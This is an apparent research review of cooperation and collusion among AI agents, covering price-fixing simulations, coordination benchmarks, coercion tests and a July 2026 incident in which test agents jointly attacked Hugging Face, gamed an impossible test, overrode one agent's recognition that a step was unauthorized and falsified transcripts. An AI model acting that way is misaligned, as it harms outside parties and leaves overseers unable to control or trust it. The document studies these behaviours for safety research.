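The share of agents needed to change a convention depends on which convention is in place. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found a pair of conventions where a few percent of agents could force a change in one direction but only a clear majority could reverse it. They also found that a smaller minority could succeed by first moving the population to a third convention, although this was rare.

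The threshold also depends on how well connected the committed agents are. Passaro and colleagues simulated networks of 10,000 agents, using choice probabilities taken from four LLMs. On the most uneven network, the median threshold was 3 percent when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16 percent when they held random positions, and 35 percent when they held the least-connected positions.

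In pure coordination, an exploiter gains nothing by replacing one convention with another. But suppose bakeries pay on delivery and dishonest mills want payment in advance. A few well-connected mills might change the practice for everyone by refusing any other terms. Honest bakeries could use the same method to change it back, so stubbornness doesn't clearly favor either side.

As with extortion, quick adaptation makes an agent easier to push around. In the two-letter test, agents switched letters 97 percent of the time after a failed first attempt. This helps a new population reach agreement, but it also means agents tend to follow whoever won't adapt. An agent might do better to adapt quickly when no convention exists and slowly once one does.

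### Why pairs of coding agents did worse than one

Naming letters is much simpler than most joint work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents had to add different features to the same program. The features were compatible but usually involved overlapping code. The agents worked on separate copies of the program and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two copies and tested both features.

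Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that wrote both features. Across five models, the success rate was on average 30 percent lower for pairs than for a single agent. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. This reduced conflicts between their edits but did not significantly improve their success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand and attributed 42 percent to agents ignoring what their partners said they were doing, 32 percent to broken or uncheckable commitments, and 26 percent to poor communication.

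Neither agent gained from the other's failure, so cooperators can lose a lot through incompetence even when no one is exploiting them. Part of the gap may come from the setup, because a single agent could see all the code while each agent in a pair had to rely on its partner's report of what had changed.

Better organization seems to help. *Relic* (2026) presents a framework for organizing teams of agents and tests it on 47 of these tasks with the newer Claude Opus 4.6. One agent completed 26, an ordinary pair completed 13, and a pair using the framework completed 28. The model was the same each time, so the pair's improvement came from the framework.

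The results also depend on the kind of work. In *MECoBench* (2026), which uses tasks in simulated physical environments, most models did better with a second agent than alone. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which also uses such tasks, average success fell from 48.8 percent with two agents to 43.1 percent with four, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 held up comparatively well.

### Coordinating with strangers

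Agents that train together can develop private conventions that are useless with anyone else. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Strangers who aim for a full point have nine identical levers to choose from, so they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They do much better with the tenth lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

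An agent that trains with itself learns to pull a particular 1-point lever, and then fails with a new partner that has learned to pull a different one. Other-play prevents this by randomly relabeling the game for each player during training. An agent can't rely on "lever four" if its partner may see that lever as lever seven, so it learns to pull the 0.9-point lever.

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. Agents trained by self-play scored 23.97 with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents from separate training runs. Other-play raised the score with agents from separate runs to 15.32, and adding another training task raised it to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

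LLM agents can also use the meanings of words to coordinate, but this doesn't always help. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. The first player can signal without losing points by switching a light on or off, or give up 5 points to remove a wall and let the other see the animal. Strangers don't know whether "on" means cat or dog, so signaling earns them nothing on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5 points.

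Most pairs of different models scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro used "on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each described its choice as natural. Alphabetical order doesn't determine the choice either, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast failed often in seven of the study's nine tasks.

More capable models weren't reliably better. Two fairly small models removed the wall almost every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2. A short written rule against arbitrary conventions made agents remove the wall consistently. But when agents had time to develop a convention, as in other tasks, the same rule made them too cautious to try.

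Aharon and colleagues compared LLMs with people on 28 questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they favored central options and missed cultural cues. Asking for the most culturally relevant answer brought the models up to human level or above. More reasoning didn't help, and sometimes ended with a model choosing the first item in a shuffled list. The main comparison used older open models, so newer ones may do better.

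An agent can cause problems by thinking further ahead than its partner. According to *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), agents coordinate best when they reason about each other to the same depth. If the truck repeats yesterday's choice while the van tries to anticipate a change, the van's extra step of reasoning makes them fail to coordinate.

### Whether strangers are a safer target than copies

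Developers could train agents to coordinate with copies of themselves or with unfamiliar partners. Suppose drivers on the lane meet at random, 60 percent of them use one popular model, and 10 percent use each of four others. The table compares a skill that makes copies match every time with one that makes any two drivers match 80 percent of the time.

| | Popular model | Each smaller model | Average |
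|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither skill** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Skill with copies** | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| **Skill with everyone** | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The popular model's users do equally well whether models can coordinate only with copies of themselves or with other models too, but everyone else does much better with the broader skill. If models can coordinate only with copies, businesses also have a reason to switch to the popular model, even if it is no better in other ways.

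Copies may also be able to cooperate against outsiders without exchanging a message. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had 13 models play single-round games without communication, telling each one only that its partner ran on the same model. In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs of GPT-5.6 Luna agents got about half of the possible gain over mutual defection. Two mills that used the same model to set prices could cooperate in this way at the bakeries' expense. But several smaller models did very badly in games where they had to choose different actions, because copies tend to make the same choice. And in Hayler and colleagues' light game, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 percent of games, but in only about 5 percent when it was told that its partner was a copy. It then switched on the light no matter which animal it saw, so the signal was useless.

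Skill at coordinating with strangers looks safer mainly because it discourages private codes. If an unfamiliar partner can understand what an agent is doing, a human supervisor probably has a better chance of understanding it too. But the same skill could help exploiters recruit accomplices they have never met.

Training agents to coordinate with strangers doesn't remove their ability to coordinate with copies, either. Hu and colleagues' other-play agents still scored 23.93 with their training partners, almost the same as ordinary agents. A developer worried about copies working together would need another safeguard, such as using different models to check each other's work.

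## Observation of markets and deployed agents

Most experiments leave out third parties, such as the bakeries that pay more when two mills fix the price of flour. Such experiments can show that a skill helps every player without showing whom else it hurts. Real markets include these third parties, but researchers can observe much less there than in a laboratory.

### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

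Algorithmic collusion means that pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed how this can happen in a simulated market with two sellers. Each seller used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error how much each choice is worth. The program keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each price, given the prices both sellers charged in the last round. With 15 possible prices, the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round, the program updates one of them:

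new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α is how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ is how much the program values future profit. The main tests set α to 0.15 and δ to 0.95. The programs started with random prices and gradually shifted to those with the highest estimates. They couldn't communicate, and they knew nothing about the market at the start.

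On a scale where 0 percent is the competitive profit and 100 percent is what a monopolist would earn, the two programs reached 85 percent on average. Three programs reached 64 percent and four reached 56 percent.

Calvano and colleagues tested why neither seller undercut the other by forcing one program to cut its price for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The cut lowered the first program's long-run profit by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable more than 95 percent of the time. Programs that had no memory, or that gave little weight to future profits, charged close to competitive prices. The high prices therefore depended on remembering and punishing defection, which is also how reciprocators sustain cooperation in the repeated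 prisoner's dilemma.

We can calculate what buyers lose using the simulation's demand formula. The table assumes 100 potential customers and a production cost of 1 per unit. Buyers' surplus is what the product is worth to them minus what they pay.

| | Price | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition** | 1.47 | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| **A typical learned price** | 1.78 | 64.6 | 44.0 | 108.6 |
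| **Monopoly** | 1.93 | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

At the learned price, the sellers gain 20 points and the buyers lose 27.5. The buyers' loss is larger because some customers stop buying. So under the welfare reading, the programs' skill passes only if we leave out the buyers.

The sellers are also hard to classify as cooperators or exploiters, because they act like reciprocators toward each other and exploiters toward their customers.

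### Pricing agents that need no training

Q-learning is too slow for most real markets. At one typical setting, the programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to stabilize, whereas LLM agents can start setting prices immediately.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in a similar market in runs of 300 rounds. They instructed each agent to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention colluding or retaliating. The agents didn't know that their competitor was an AI, and they could communicate only through their prices.

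The researchers tested two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A business could therefore collude because of a harmless-looking sentence in its agent's instructions.

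The agents wrote plans for the next round, so Fish and colleagues could test why the agents avoided price cuts. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent set substantially higher prices as a result, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause.

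The main findings also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and when the two sellers used different kinds of pricing agent. A developer can't rule out this sort of collusion just by making sure competitors use different models.

Sellers can also avoid competing by specializing. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between them. Two mills could do the same if one stopped selling rye flour and the other stopped selling white.

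Some businesses already use generative AI to help set prices. Fish and colleagues give Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, as examples. They also cite a finding that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, although firms already gaining market power may have been more likely to adopt it. None of this shows that LLM agents have colluded outside a simulation.

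### German petrol stations

The best field evidence concerns an earlier generation of pricing software, which became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied changes in stations' margins (the retail price minus the wholesale price). Germany requires stations to disclose their prices, so the researchers had detailed price records, but no list of which stations had bought the software.

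They inferred it from sudden changes in how each station set prices. Two of the researchers explain the method in a summary, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The study looked at four markers:

- how many times a day a station changed its price;
- how quickly it responded to competitors;
- how strongly it responded to changes in the price of crude oil;
- how strongly it responded to local weather.

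For each marker, the researchers found the week with the strongest evidence of a break in a station's behavior. They counted the station as an adopter if at least two of its four breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this condition, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was arriving.

A station that buys software may differ from its neighbors in other ways, such as having a more ambitious manager. The study therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of whether the brand's headquarters supported it. A decision at headquarters should depend little on the circumstances of any one station.

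On this basis, adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors, which suggests that the software did more than help stations predict demand, since better predictions should have helped stations without competitors too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and were then almost 40 percent higher than in markets where none had.

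Market margins therefore did not detectably change when only one station adopted the software and its rivals set prices by hand. In markets where every station adopted it, stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. We would expect this if the software was punishing price cuts, as the simulated programs did.

An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020), used three markers and an eight-week window. It classified about 30 percent of stations as adopters and found smaller effects, with margins up 9 percent overall and 28 percent in two-station markets where both adopted. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, although both versions found the same contrast between partial and full adoption. The 28 percent increase came to 2.2 cents a litre,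 or about €1.10 on a 50-litre tank. It appeared only about a year after both stations had adopted, which suggests that the software had to learn to keep prices high.

Mistakes in identifying adopters could make the effect look smaller than it is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 stations have the software, and it raises their margins by 20 percent. A test flags 160 of these stations and another 40 that don't have it. Margins then rise by an average of 16 percent among flagged stations and 1 percent among the rest, so comparing the two groups gives an estimated effect of 15 percent.

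Higher margins also have explanations other than collusion. Brown and MacKay show in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that simple pricing algorithms can raise prices even when firms compete. For example, a mill that knows its rival's software will match any discount within minutes has little reason to offer one. Clark and Ershov add that stations in the same town may have bought the same software, in which case the provider might be coordinating them. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any software firm or petrol brand.

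The cause makes little difference to motorists, but it matters in court because competition law in most countries targets agreements between firms. Stations that each decide separately to buy software haven't made such an agreement.

### What a seller's record is worth

Reputation gives buyers some protection against individual sellers, and online markets have produced a lot of evidence about how much. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues had a dealer sell matched lots of vintage postcards under his established seller name and under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay about 8 percent more when they saw the established name. Because the same person sold both, his honesty and skill can't explain the difference.

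The premium rewards cooperators, but it may not be enough to deter an exploiter. Suppose a seller takes $100 for an item and ships nothing, which gains it at most $100. If it then loses an $8 premium on every later sale of the same size, its losses exceed $100 only after 13 more sales. A seller who plans to leave the market sooner has little to lose. In the same experiment, one or two negative comments had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay a new seller, so a short bad record may not cost the seller much either.

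Honest buyers can unintentionally make records less informative. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that ratings in an online market rose over time because people felt pressure not to harm the person they were rating. If a bakery gives five stars to every mill that delivers at all, the next bakery can't tell a reliable mill from a barely adequate one.

Exploiters can also buy a good record. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. Bought reviews briefly raised a product's average rating and had a large effect on sales. When sellers stopped buying them, ratings fell and one-star reviews became more common, which suggests that the products were mostly low quality. Here skill at managing a reputation helped exploiters at the expense of buyers and honest competitors.

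This evidence comes from people trading with people. AI agents could compare far more records than a human buyer could, but exploiters could also use agents to write convincing fake reviews. Anthropic's Project Deal provides little evidence about reputation among strangers, because its Claude agents traded on behalf of colleagues in one office.

### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

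The agents were trying to get a passing score on a cybersecurity test, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. They cooperated well by most standards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they divided the work and offered expertise in exchange for help. METR found that one agent coordinated much of the effort and that the group developed signals for pausing or stopping work. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to take part in experiments whose results would be useful to the others. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

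An agent that risks its own score to help its partners is behaving like a cooperator toward them. But Hugging Face, which had no part in the arrangement, suffered the damage. A test of asymmetric benefit that looked only at the agents would have missed this harm, and the group may have included no exploiter to compare them with. The agents didn't benefit either, since OpenAI reports that the effort did not improve their scores.

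Their coordination also had weaknesses. Agents sometimes interfered with each other's work, and they didn't consistently distrust goals from other agents. One agent stopped because it recognized that its next step was unauthorized, but another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. An exploiter that joined such a group might be able to direct it without much skill.

Agents with the same opportunity to coordinate did not all take it. A discussion of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, quotes a case in which an agent decided that the activity was malicious and refused to take part.

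OpenAI trains some of its models to work in teams and believes this training led to the unauthorized collaboration. If so, teaching agents to cooperate on approved tasks may also lead them to cooperate where nobody wants them to. That would make it harder to advance coordination safely, even though coordination looked like the least disputed cooperative skill in experiments.

### Missing comparisons and unreported cases

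OpenAI's explanation is still a judgment about the cause, because nobody has published a comparison with an otherwise identical model that had no training in teamwork. The petrol study, by contrast, could use stations without the software as a comparison. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators would have to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts, and ideally retrain models without certain data to see what changes.

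The record of what happened is incomplete. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents it describes as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted.

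It is also unclear how typical the incident was. The agents that joined the attack were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched in these tests, and they were running with fewer safeguards than its public products. But when OpenAI looked back at training, it found rare cases of similar collaboration, which suggests that developers may overlook coordination that causes no damage.

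Collusion on prices is even easier to miss. A bakery that pays too much for flour because its suppliers collude sees only a high price, which could also be the result of a bad harvest. By 2023, tenants and others in the United States had filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, but these are only allegations, and their number depends partly on where lawyers decide to look.

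## How to test directly whether a capability favors cooperators

The Hugging Face incident had no comparison group, but researchers can build one into an experiment. To test whether a skill favors cooperators, they would vary whether agents have the skill, whether those agents are cooperators or exploiters, and how many of their partners are of each kind.

Suppose the skill is working out what a partner cares about in a negotiation. Researchers could train one copy of a model in this skill and give a second copy the same amount of training in something unrelated, such as formatting invoices. They would turn some agents from each copy into cooperators and others into exploiters, then put them in simulated flour markets where 25, 50 or 75 percent of agents are cooperators. All agents would have the skill in half of the markets and none would in the rest. This is a factorial design, which covers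 every combination of the things that vary, in this case the share of cooperators and whether agents have the skill. Researchers would then compute separate average scores for cooperators and exploiters in each of the six kinds of market.

Further runs could give the skill to only one side, since exploiters may acquire it first. The markets also need outsiders, such as households that buy bread but take no part in deals over flour.

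### An invented example

The numbers below are made up to show how the results of such an experiment would work.

| | Without the skill | With the skill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperators** | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| **Exploiters** | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| **Outsiders** | 30 | 20 | −10 |

Cooperators gain 7 points more from the skill than exploiters do, so it passes the test under the gap reading. But exploiters still earn more than cooperators. If half the agents are cooperators and agents multiply in proportion to their payoffs, the skill slows the cooperators' decline but doesn't stop it. Their share falls to 48.7 percent in the next generation with the skill, compared with 44.4 percent without it.

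The effect on welfare depends on how many outsiders there are. With equal numbers of cooperators and exploiters, participants gain 11.5 points on average. If there are as many outsiders as participants, average welfare over everyone rises by

(11.5 − 10)/2 = 0.75

If there are twice as many outsiders, the change is

(11.5 − 2 × 10)/3 ≈ −2.8

The sign changes at 1.15 outsiders per participant. In a simulation, researchers choose this ratio, so they could get either verdict by adding or removing households. It would be better to report the three changes separately and take the number of outsiders from a real market.

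The gap is also harder to measure than either side's gain, because it combines four averages, each with its own random error. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points from run to run, and the errors are independent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the cooperators' gain of 15 points, researchers would need about 28 runs with the skill and 28 without. To detect the gap of 7 points, they would need about 256 runs for each of the four averages. An experiment can therefore be large enough to show that a skill helps cooperators but far too small to show that it helps them more than exploiters.

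### The closest existing experiments

No published study appears to have measured the full gap, which would mean switching a skill on and off for both cooperators and exploiters, testing several mixes of partners, and including outsiders. The closest is Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment, in which models rewrote their strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If we treat rewriting as the skill and again weight aggressive, cooperative and neutral opponents equally, his payoff tables give the following changes in points per round.

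| Model | Cooperative strategies | Aggressive strategies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | +0.28 | +1.06 | −0.78 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | −0.05 | +0.69 | −0.74 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | −0.28 | +0.07 | −0.35 |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | −0.16 | +0.19 | −0.35 |

Aggressive strategies gained more from rewriting than cooperative ones with all four models, and with three of the models cooperative strategies earned less than before. With GPT-5.4 Mini, the selection reading again differs from the gap reading, because rewriting also made cooperative strategies more likely to take over. In populations that started evenly split, they took over in 70 percent of runs, up from 53 percent, mostly at the expense of neutral strategies.

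All the strategies were rewritten at once, so the gap is hard to interpret. When an aggressive strategy's payoff rises, it may have improved, or its opponents may have become easier to exploit. Rewriting is also a general way to improve an answer, so the result doesn't show which social skill helped. The game also has no outsiders, so the result can't show how the change would affect them.

Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules of the game, for instance by letting agents meet again, but didn't change the agents' skills. Without any rule that supported cooperation, the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, died out as the population adapted, and everyone's payoffs fell. A test of a skill could likewise let the mix of agents change over time.

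### From Melting Pot to the Concordia contest

Other researchers have tried to measure cooperative skill as a whole. Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds for agents that learn by trial and error, tests whether the agents can cooperate with partners they have never met. In 2023, the Cooperative AI Foundation funded a contest based on Melting Pot. The contest covered coordination, bargaining and enforcement, and drew 672 submissions from 117 teams.

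A successor in 2024 used language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, a December 2025 paper, reports how well the agents found mutual gains in new settings and with unfamiliar partners. Twenty-five teams submitted final agents. They all had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so richer teams couldn't win by using a better one. The teams wrote only the code around the model, such as instructions, memory and calculations.

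The agents haggled over fruit, arranged to meet friends at a pub, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between two villages, and took part in a reality show based on games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Copies of the submitted agent made up most of the group in "resident" scenarios, while in "visitor" scenarios the agent joined a group whose members mostly behaved differently from it. The organizers kept the final scenarios secret so that teams couldn't prepare for them.

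The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the "rational agent". Scores were lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior. Each requirement lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

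Persuasion was the main skill that separated the best agents from the baseline. Exploiters could use it too, but the organizers designed the contest to reward mutual gains. Since the teams' contributions were code around a shared model, researchers could rerun the same code with instructions to exploit, in settings that reward exploitation, and compare how much it helps exploiters with how much it helped cooperators.

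The contest did show how much partners matter. The agent in2ai_megamind ranked first in the main evaluation but last of six, behind the baseline, in the final round, where it had to play with other leading agents. The winner had previously ranked fourth. Several teams also reported that their agents scored much higher on the practice scenarios than on the secret ones, so some of their apparent cooperative skill in practice may have been familiarity with the tasks.

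### Testing one property at a time

If the bakery's agent does badly in a simulated market, it may have believed a lie, misread the mill's priorities or made a mistake in arithmetic. We can't tell which from a score for the whole scenario. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli proposes testing individual properties of agents instead.

Testing whether a capability favors cooperators requires two kinds of research. One measures how the capability affects interactions between agents. For example, a 2024 study found that agents used a shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did. The other measures how strongly a given agent has the capability. Researchers could combine the two to predict how an agent will behave in settings they haven't simulated.

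Tilli lists 27 properties, including persuasiveness, coerciveness, skill at judging whom to trust, and how easily others can exploit the agent. She doesn't classify them, because whether a property is good or bad depends on the agent's other properties and on where people use it. Simulated scenarios would still help check predictions, especially since the list may leave out something important.

Tilli's proposal fits the factorial design well. Her first kind of research examines how a property changes outcomes, and the criterion requires measuring this separately for cooperators and exploiters. Suppose skill at judging trustworthiness raises average earnings by 5 points. Cooperators could be gaining 10 points and exploiters nothing, or the reverse, and a study that reported only the average would not show which.

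Another project starts from outcomes. The Foundation gave Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan $347,424 to develop measures that reward both concern for others' welfare and competence in promoting it. Such a measure could identify agents that are good to deal with. But an agent that cares about others but lacks skill might get the same score as a skilled agent that doesn't care, so the measure would have to report the two components separately to help with asymmetric benefit.

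### Measuring coercive skill

A developer also needs to know how much exploiters gain from the skills they acquire. Sophia Hatz's Cooperative AI Foundation project on coercive capabilities addresses this question. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which Hatz also co-authored, measured how well AI agents can influence each other through persuasion, deception and coercion.

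In one of its tests, two agents had to agree on a time for a meeting between their users. The first agent was told to negotiate fairly in the baseline condition, and to get its preferred time by one of the three methods in the others. The first agent scored 1 for its preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a bad time or no meeting.

| Method | Got its preferred time | No agreement |
|---|---|---|
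| **Fair negotiation** | 2.7% | – |
| **Persuasion** | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| **Deception** | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| **Coercion** | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Deception raised the agent's average score by 0.29. Persuasion made almost no difference on average. When its partner offered a compromise, the agent often held out for its preferred time, and both ended up with no meeting. Coercion helped in 9 of the 18 pairings of models and hurt in 7. The coercion runs allowed fewer turns than the others, so the 44.7 percent figure may be too high.

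These results suggest that a partner willing to walk away gives cooperators some protection against pressure, but less against lies. The study didn't measure how much a cooperator would gain from the same skills, for instance by making credible promises.

The instructions also changed several things at once. The baseline agent negotiated fairly, while the others had a more selfish goal and a method for achieving it. The agents also didn't stick to their methods. In other tests, where one agent reviewed another's requests, 57 percent of the transcripts from agents told to persuade honestly contained a false claim. Smith and colleagues therefore describe their results as the effects of telling an agent to use a method, which may differ from the effects of the method itself.

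Refusals cause a similar problem. Claude Opus 4.6 made a threat in only 17 of 2,221 runs, so we know it was unwilling to threaten but not how effective its threats would have been. Other tests measure willingness on purpose. Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) put a model in charge of a subordinate that refused to do a task, without telling the manager to use threats (*Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management*). Anthropic's models never escalated to threats, while all the others did. Someone building an exploiter might be able to train away a model's reluctance, so a low score on such a test is weak evidence that the skill is safe to spread.

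### Adding one skill and nothing else

Comparing a strong model with a weak one doesn't isolate the effect of cooperative skill, because the two differ in many ways and the stronger one may not cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested groups of ten agents in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping others. Across eight models, general ability had almost no correlation with how many tasks the group completed (r = 0.16). The model o3-mini reached 50 percent of the best possible result, while the more capable o3 reached only 17 percent.

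Training two copies of the same model differently is a better approach, but training can have side effects. Practice at negotiating might also make an agent greedier or better at arithmetic, so researchers would have to test both copies for such changes. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants to fund research on how features of training cause agents to develop cooperative capabilities, which could make these side effects easier to predict.

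Some skills come from tools that researchers can switch on and off without retraining the agent. For example, they could give the bakery's agent access to records of the mill's past deliveries in half of the runs. This makes the comparison cleaner, although it tests access to information as well as skill at using it.

### Exploiters in name only

The simplest way to create an exploiter is to tell a model to be one, but models differ in how well they follow that instruction. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies cooperated with cooperative opponents in 2.5 percent of moves, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's did so in 63 percent. Willis and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academic scientists sharing their findings, but complied when they changed the scenario to commercial engineering.

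The result can be distorted if some supposed exploiters don't really try to exploit. Suppose, in the invented example, that half of them behave and score like cooperators. The exploiter group's measured average is 45 without the skill and 56.5 with it, a gain of 11.5 points. The measured gap between the cooperators' gain and the exploiters' gain falls from 7 points to 3.5, even though the skill's effect on real exploiters hasn't changed.

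Researchers can reduce this problem by checking how agents behave before including them, as Willis and colleagues did for each group of strategies. They could also create exploiters both by instruction and by training, and see whether the gap stays the same. But Tilli warns that current agents often aren't very good at pursuing goals. An agent might cooperate because it failed to notice that it could profit by cheating, and a more competent successor might notice.

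### Familiar games and recognizable tests

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many books and articles, so models' training data probably includes a great deal about how to play it. Willis and colleagues tried to disguise the game as a diplomatic negotiation over trade, among other things, but the models still seemed to recognize its structure and applied well-known strategies from game theory. If a skill consists partly of remembering such strategies, it may be much less useful in a real negotiation.

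More complex scenarios are harder for an agent to recognize, but their results are harder to explain. The flour market could be a compromise if researchers changed the goods, payoffs and number of sellers for each run. The agent would then have to work out where cooperation is beneficial, while researchers would still know the right answer.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Smith and colleagues didn't control for this and say it could push their results either way, because a suspicious model might follow its safety training more closely or feel free to misbehave when nothing is at stake. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, models chose more coercive actions when the prompt presented the situation as a live opportunity to acquire territory. Brazilek and colleagues found that models other than Anthropic's were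 highly coercive when they were a subordinate's manager instead of its peer. This framing also made models more aware that they were in a test, so it is unclear how much of the coercion the role itself caused.

The factorial design partly protects the result from agents' suspicion that they are being tested. If suspicion lowers every group's score by 5 points, with or without the skill, the gap between cooperators' and exploiters' gains stays the same. But suppose it affects only skilled exploiters, who see an obvious chance to cheat and suspect a trap. In the invented example, their score falls from 58 to 53, so their gain from the skill shrinks from 8 points to 3 and the gap grows from 7 to 12, which makes the skill look safer than it is. Researchers could check whether skilled exploiters mention a test more often than the other agents do, though a model may suspect one without mentioning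 it.
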